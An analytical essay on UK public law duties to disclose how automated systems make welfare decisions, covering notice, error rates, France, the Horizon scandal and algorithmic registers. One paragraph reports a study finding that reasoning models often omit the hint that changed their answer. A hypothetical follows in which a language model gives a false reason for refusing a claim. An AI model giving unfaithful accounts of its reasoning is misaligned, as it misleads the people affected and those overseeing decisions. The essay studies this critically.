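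The council must also decide which kinds of mistake matter most. Williams illustrates this with an imaginary system that picks out suns from 23 shapes, made up of 14 suns and 9 lightning bolts. It selects seven shapes, four of which are suns, so its precision is 4 out of 7, or 57 percent. Its sensitivity, the share of all the suns that it found, is 4 out of 14, or 29 percent. It classifies 10 of the 23 shapes correctly.

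If the suns were cancers, doctors would worry most about the ten the system missed. If they were fraudulent benefit claims, the three lightning bolts would matter a great deal, because each would be an honest person whose payments the council might stop. An official who decides by feel never has to state how many honest claimants' payments she would stop to catch one more fraud. Someone who sets up a scoring system more or less has to, and a court can ask whether the choice was reasonable. Williams predicts that claimants will challenge such choices and that judges will defer less to public bodies as the choices become visible, and she thinks this is worth accepting.

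All of this usefully clarifies the system's design. But the claimant would learn only what kinds of mistake the council was prepared to make, not whether it had made one of them in her case.

### Could a court reject the choice of an opaque system?

A claimant might argue that the council should have bought a clearer system if one would have done the job. Williams expects courts to consider this argument as part of procedural fairness. Where the law requires proportionality, courts could also ask whether the council did more than it needed to, for instance by fully automating a decision when software that assisted an official would have been enough.

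Suppose, using invented figures, that the opaque model catches 80 in every 100 false claims and a short list of published rules catches 77. The council would struggle to justify denying every rejected claimant an explanation in order to catch three more. If the rules caught only 40, it would have a much better case. A court would need evidence about the alternatives to tell these situations apart, and a council that had never tested a simpler system would have none.

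*R (Johnson) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020), which Sales discusses, shows that a system is easier to challenge when people can read its rules. Universal credit falls as earnings rise, and the regulations counted the pay received in each monthly period. If payday fell on a weekend and an employer paid early, two salaries could fall in one period and the claimant's benefit would drop sharply. The government argued that it needed a simple rule to automate calculations for millions of people. The Court of Appeal held that the rule was irrational. The claimants could make their case because the rule was public and they could work out how it affected them.

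Judges may be reluctant to go as far as Williams expects. In *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to treat a policy as unlawful merely because it created an unacceptable risk of unfairness. As Sales explains, the claimant must show that the policy will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases, and the justices did not want courts drawn into statistical exercises. Williams does not discuss the decision, which came out a few months before her article. It weakens the case of a claimant who argues only that another system would have made fewer mistakes. Her prediction is safest for claims based on the law of notice, because the decision need not defeat a claimant who argues that the council must give people the gist and has bought a system that can never supply it. Every decision that rests on the system would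 then be unlawful.

### HP Sauce

Sometimes the claimant would not know whether the council had acted lawfully even if it disclosed everything. Williams asks the reader to imagine that how someone voted in the Brexit referendum was relevant to a public decision, and that a system inferred the vote from their shopping, including whether they bought HP Sauce. With full disclosure, a person would learn that buying the sauce had counted against her, but not whether that was lawful.

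Williams thinks most people would say brown sauce should not count, because they expect a relevant factor to have some causal connection with the matter, and brown sauce does not make anyone vote Leave. But a system that took it into account might be right more often than an official who ignored it. She leaves the question open and says the law on relevance will have to become considerably more sophisticated.

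A strict causal test would rule out too much. A conviction for burglary does not strictly cause the next burglary, but nobody thinks a parole board should ignore it. Sales has a better test, which is whether an input has an "explainable and ultimately justifiable link to the purpose in hand". He would also have the court consider how uncertain any causal relationship is. HP Sauce would fail this test however well it predicts, whereas previous convictions would pass easily. But nobody can justify an input without first identifying it. A deep-learning model may rely on a combination of forty items that has no name, and the council then cannot show that it considered only relevant things.

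### Are officials any easier to understand?

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of opaque software apply a double standard. Officials cannot inspect their own brains, and the reasons they give may be rationalizations of decisions they reached on a hunch. If people let officials explain a decision by what they believed and wanted to achieve, it seems unfair to demand a full account of a machine's inner workings.

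Williams has her own doubts about officials, so she would agree with much of this. But the objection does not weaken her argument much, because the notice cases are about human decision-makers. Prison staff told Bourgass that he was "an unacceptable risk", and the Supreme Court still said he was entitled to more. A court wants a reason that the public body is prepared to defend, and it can overturn the decision if that reason is bad, whatever the official was actually thinking. A council that relies on an unexplained score may have no such reason to give.

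Automated decisions could even face an easier standard than decisions made by officials. Courts usually distrust reasons that an official gives only after someone has challenged the decision. Sales thinks courts should in principle be more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, because it may be hard to get reasons from a system when it makes the decision. He still wants judges to examine those reasons carefully.

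Williams's article predates ChatGPT, and the systems she discusses mostly produce scores and classifications. Language models can now write a plausible reason for almost anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that such models write out before answering reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

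The result matters for Williams's approach, which depends on people being able to answer the case against them, although those models are now old and a quiz differs from a benefits decision. Suppose a language model recommends stopping the claimant's payments and writes that her savings are too high, when the deciding factor was an old note on her file in which an officer called her "difficult". She could prove that the money belongs to her sister and still lose, because she would not have addressed the note. The council could at least delete the note and run the claim again to see whether the recommendation changed, which it cannot do with an official who has already read the file.

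## What should a duty of disclosure contain?

The *Bourgass* standard, which requires enough detail to answer the case, doesn't much help a council official draft a refusal letter or a contract for a new system. In their *Data & Policy* article, Williams and colleagues tried to be more specific by setting out what words like "transparency" and "explainability" should each require somebody to do. Official guidelines on AI were full of such words, and their writers often used two words for one idea or one word for two.

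### From transparency to accountability

They classify each concept by the stage at which it matters and who has to act first. An operator "pushes" information by volunteering it, and a challenger "pulls" information by asking for it. Calling a disclosure "push" does not mean that the law requires it, since a legal duty needs a separate source.

Transparency means that relevant information is readily available: that a system exists, what data it uses and how it works. The government pushes this information out without being asked. The council would be transparent if it announced on its website that it scores hardship claims with a model trained on ten thousand past claims.

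Interpretability, or intelligibility, means that people can understand this information. For most readers that requires plain language. In its technical sense, the word means that someone can follow how the inputs produce the result. Some models make this easy. In a linear model, every extra £100 of savings changes the score by the same amount. In a monotonic model the amount may vary, but more savings always move the score in the same direction. A sparse model has few inputs to follow.

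Explainability requires more, because the operator has to select from this material and give an account to a particular audience. It combines push and pull, since the operator should offer an explanation and also respond when someone asks for a more specific one. The co-authors use a list from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, which covers the reasons for a result, the people responsible, the data, and what the operator has done about fairness, performance and the system's wider effects. A claimant would probably start with the reasons and the data.

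Traceability means keeping records of how people built the system and what it did. The co-authors describe it as the evidence for everything else, but leave it largely outside the scope of their article. That is a pity, because records can't be disclosed unless someone has kept them.

Reviewability, which some guidelines call auditability, gives outsiders the records and access they need to check a system for themselves. Norval, Cobbe and Singh proposed the term because an operator that chooses what to explain may leave out the part that matters.

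Accountability comes last. In Binns's version, which the article quotes, one party owes another a justification for what it did and may face a sanction if the other finds that justification inadequate.

### Who answers to whom?

Williams and colleagues' main thesis is that the other duties have little practical effect unless someone can hold the operator to account for breaching them. Otherwise, a council could promise every claimant an explanation, send none, and face no consequences. The co-authors accept that openness has some value in itself, because it treats people as people, but they think its chief practical benefit is exposing failures that somebody can then act on.

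To decide what an operator must disclose, they adapt five questions from Bovens, Goodin and Schillemans and add a sixth, "how". They first ask why accountability is wanted, because that affects the other answers. If the aim is compensation, the likely route is a lawsuit, in which whoever caused the harm answers to the victim and is judged by the legal standard of negligence. If the aim is to change the law, politicians answer to voters and are judged by public opinion. An organisation that never settles these questions may fail to satisfy anyone because it tries to answer to everyone, a problem the political scientist Jonathan Koppell called "multiple accountabilities disorder".

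This checklist is useful but leaves open how much detail is enough. Its legal examples come mainly from negligence and criminal law, where the parties normally have to disclose documents. Judicial review usually has no such requirement, so claimants have the least power to obtain information in the kind of case Williams cares most about.

### One refused claim

The co-authors' questions fit the hardship claimant easily enough, though their paper does not work through a benefits claim. She wants to correct a mistake, or to overturn the refusal if it was unlawful (why). She can ask the council to look again and then go to court (how). The council has to answer (who), even if a supplier built the model, and it answers to her and then to a judge (to whom). It must defend both the refusal and its use of the model (for what), and public law sets the standard (by what measure). A reasonable duty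 might then look like this.

| | Contents |
|---|---|
| The council volunteers | The fact that a model scored her claim; her score of 0.81 and the cut-off of 0.8; the main facts that counted against her, where they came from and why they should count; how to have an officer reconsider |
| She can demand | Every input about her; how the score would change if an input were wrong; the officer's notes; how often the model wrongly flags honest claims; its known faults |
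| A court would need | How staff labelled the old claims; test results before and after launch; the equality assessment; why the council rejected simpler systems; a witness who can explain all this |

Suppose she learns from the letter that savings of £6,400 raised her score. She replies that £1,000 of that money belongs to her sister, the council runs the claim again, and the score falls to 0.79. She gets her payment without a court examining the model. If the council plans to stop a payment she already receives, it should send her the same information before it acts.

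The row an item goes in matters because she cannot ask for the error rate of a model she has never heard of. The council has to tell her that the model exists, and UK law does not reliably ensure that it does. The new data protection safeguards do not apply if an officer is meaningfully involved in the decision (Huq, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, 2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard that people often do not know AI is affecting them (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

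### Why not just publish the source code?

Source code is the set of instructions that programmers write. In a rules-based system, it contains the rule about £6,000 of savings. With machine learning, it may contain only instructions for training a model, and much the same code could be used to train one to recognise tumours. The numbers the model learned from the old claims are usually in a separate file, and the claimant would learn almost nothing from reading them.

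Williams therefore expects publication to be very helpful for rules-based systems and much less so for machine learning. She and her co-authors also quote Kroll and colleagues, who consider source code "often neither necessary" nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. A tester may be able to learn what she needs without the code, for example by entering invented claims and watching the scores change, while an expert with the full code may still be unable to tell whether it treats people fairly.

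Williams cites France as a country that goes further, saying that users of ADM must release their source code and the government must publish any code it uses. She leaves out the most relevant part of French law, which is its more specific rules for individual decisions. The French code on relations between the public and the administration does treat government source code as a document people can request, with exceptions for matters such as security. But it also requires the authority to tell the person that it used an algorithm in making a decision. If the person asks, the authority must explain intelligibly how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data the algorithm used and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters, with any weights, it applied to the person's situation. The legal charity Public Law Project (2023) also stressed these features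 when it urged the UK to learn from France, describing a compulsory regime that notifies people of automation and tells them enough to understand the process.

France is a better precedent for Williams than she suggests, because it combines push and pull and focuses on the person. Its rule on weights suits a formula that gives points for income or family size better than a neural network, whose weights do not correspond to reasons. France's Constitutional Council dealt with part of this problem in 2018, when it ruled that an authority must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm handled a person's case, and so may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control. Williams predicts that English courts will reason similarly about systems too opaque to supply the gist.

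### Lessons from the Post Office

Williams returned to record-keeping in a 2024 lecture, *Accountable Algorithms and Criminal Justice*. Her example was Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches in 2000 and replaced with an online version in 2010. Both versions were unreliable and produced unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office denied there was a problem and prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, alleging that they had stolen the money. In December 2019 it settled a civil case with 555 claimants for £58 million. After legal fees, the claimants received £12 million, or about £22,000 each.

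English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and its supplier held most of the evidence about Horizon. Williams presents a solution from Paul Marshall, a barrister, and eight co-authors, most of them specialists in computing or statistics. Anyone who relies on computer evidence would first disclose, in an easy-to-read form, the system's known bugs, audits, error reports and changes, along with the standards its developers followed. If the disclosure gave grounds for doubt, that party would have to prove that the problems did not affect the evidence. Showing that the system usually worked would not be enough, because a reliable system can still contain the bug that caused a particular shortfall.

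Williams adds that this depends on somebody having kept the records, which requires a technical solution as well as a legal rule. She describes RAInS, a project that developed software to record a system's provenance, meaning where its parts came from and what people did to them, from design to use. This fills much of the gap that the Data & Policy article left on traceability.

The proposal concerns evidence in court, and it fits some administrative decisions better than others. Horizon was supposed to record facts, and a public body does something similar when it imports someone's earnings from another database. If the import fails, her benefit may be wrong for the same sort of reason that a sub-postmaster's accounts were, and a list of known bugs would help her a lot. A fraud score, however, is a prediction, so the council's model could be free of bugs and still be wrong about a third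 of the people it flags. The council should therefore also disclose how often its past predictions proved right.

The requirement to prove reliability would be a bigger change in judicial review than in a criminal trial. Prosecutors already have to prove guilt, whereas someone who challenges a public body normally has to show that it acted unlawfully. The initial disclosure would be easier to adopt and would take little work, since the council could compile one list of known faults and send it to anyone who asked.

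### A patchwork of duties

In a 2021 briefing for the Legal Education Foundation, a charity, Williams, Lilian Edwards and Reuben Binns found that four bodies of law govern automated decision-making in the public sector: data protection, equality, judicial review and contract. According to the summary in the Foundation's *Legal and Regulatory Frameworks Governing the use of Automated Decision Making* (2021), they considered these complex, piecemeal and insufficient to secure transparency. They also thought the law made it harder to find problems at the design stage, before anyone suffered harm.

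This is more pessimistic than the article Williams published alone later that year, in which she hoped the common law could provide much of what was needed. The two are compatible, because a court can say what a fair letter should contain even if it cannot make a council test a model before buying it. In its own response to the Commission, the Legal Education Foundation asked for a framework including public registers, independent external scrutiny and a legally enforceable right to an explanation.

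The UK now has a form of public register for algorithmic tools. Public bodies describe their tools, including what each is for and how it affects decisions, on a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government launched the ATRS in November 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024. By May 2025 there were 59 published records, 53 of them from the previous twelve months, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the Data in government blog. Public bodies had therefore published about six records in the first two and a half years. The increase after the standard became mandatory is decent evidence for Williams's view that disclosure depends on someone being accountable for it.

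The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Departments had met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool within the rules that they had identified as of March 2025. The target did not cover tools that departments had failed to identify, or those of the public bodies attached to them, although the standard is mandatory for those bodies too. It is not mandatory for local councils, so the hardship claimant's council would not have to publish anything.

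Even a perfect record would describe the model in general and contain nothing about her score. Such a record fits a row in the Data & Policy table for schemes meant to build trust, in which operators give information to the public and success is measured by public opinion. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. These are reasonable things to measure, but people can trust a system that is treating them unlawfully.

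The Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) recommends that public bodies tell people about a tool when they communicate the decision. The charity's *Around the world in AI regulation* also calls for a statutory duty to publish on the ATRS. The charity keeps its own register, Tracking Automated Government, which listed 55 tools as of 2025, according to its *Public law litigation in the automated state*. An outside register does not depend on a department's willingness to describe its own tools, but it can list only what outsiders manage to discover. The Open Rights Group's *New report* of October 2026 accuses officials of routinely citing national security to refuse or redact answers to freedom of information requests about AI in the immigration system.

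The Law Commission may eventually propose something more coherent. In its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025), it called a legal framework for ADM arguably the most significant current challenge in public law. It also thought judicial review "not well-suited to scrutinising decisions made using ADM", so it has less confidence in the courts than Williams does. The plan, published in September 2025, begins with a scoping phase to identify important government systems and the legal barriers they face. The Commission may then recommend a general framework, reforms for particular departments or a guide to best practice. A guide would be much the weakest option, because nobody would necessarily be held accountable for ignoring it. Any new statutory duty of disclosure would still need an Act of Parliament.

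### Who has to do the work?

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Michael Veale had already objected that a right to an explanation puts the burden on the individual, who usually lacks the time, money and expertise to use it. They preferred to make organisations assess and certify their systems, and to let outside bodies check them. Williams cites their article in a footnote on the limits of transparency but does not answer the objection.

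It is a strong objection. The Law Commission notes that courts and tribunals consider only a small subset of decisions on benefits, immigration and tax, even though appeals in some areas often succeed. Many people with a good case presumably never bring it. Someone who has just lost a housing payment is unlikely to request error rates. The 555 Horizon claimants could share the work, and they still lost most of their settlement to legal fees.

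The objection applies mainly to information that people have to request. The law of notice requires the council to write to her first, and to say enough that she can reply with a bank statement instead of an expert report. The French rules are weaker on this point because she gets the details only if she asks. But she still has to answer even a clear letter, and she cannot learn from an individual letter that the model is harsher on people from her part of town.

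Other people can look for such patterns if they have access to the records. Williams mentions threatened legal challenges to the A-level algorithm and to a Home Office tool for sorting visa applications, neither of which reached a hearing because the government abandoned both systems first. Campaign groups pursued these cases, so no single student or visa applicant had to work out what was wrong with the system. Her proposed kitemark would similarly have a regulator do some of the checking.

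An auditor, however, would not know that £1,000 in the claimant's account belongs to her sister. A duty of disclosure must therefore require the council to give the claimant a letter she can answer and auditors the records they need. The council should not be able to substitute one for the other.
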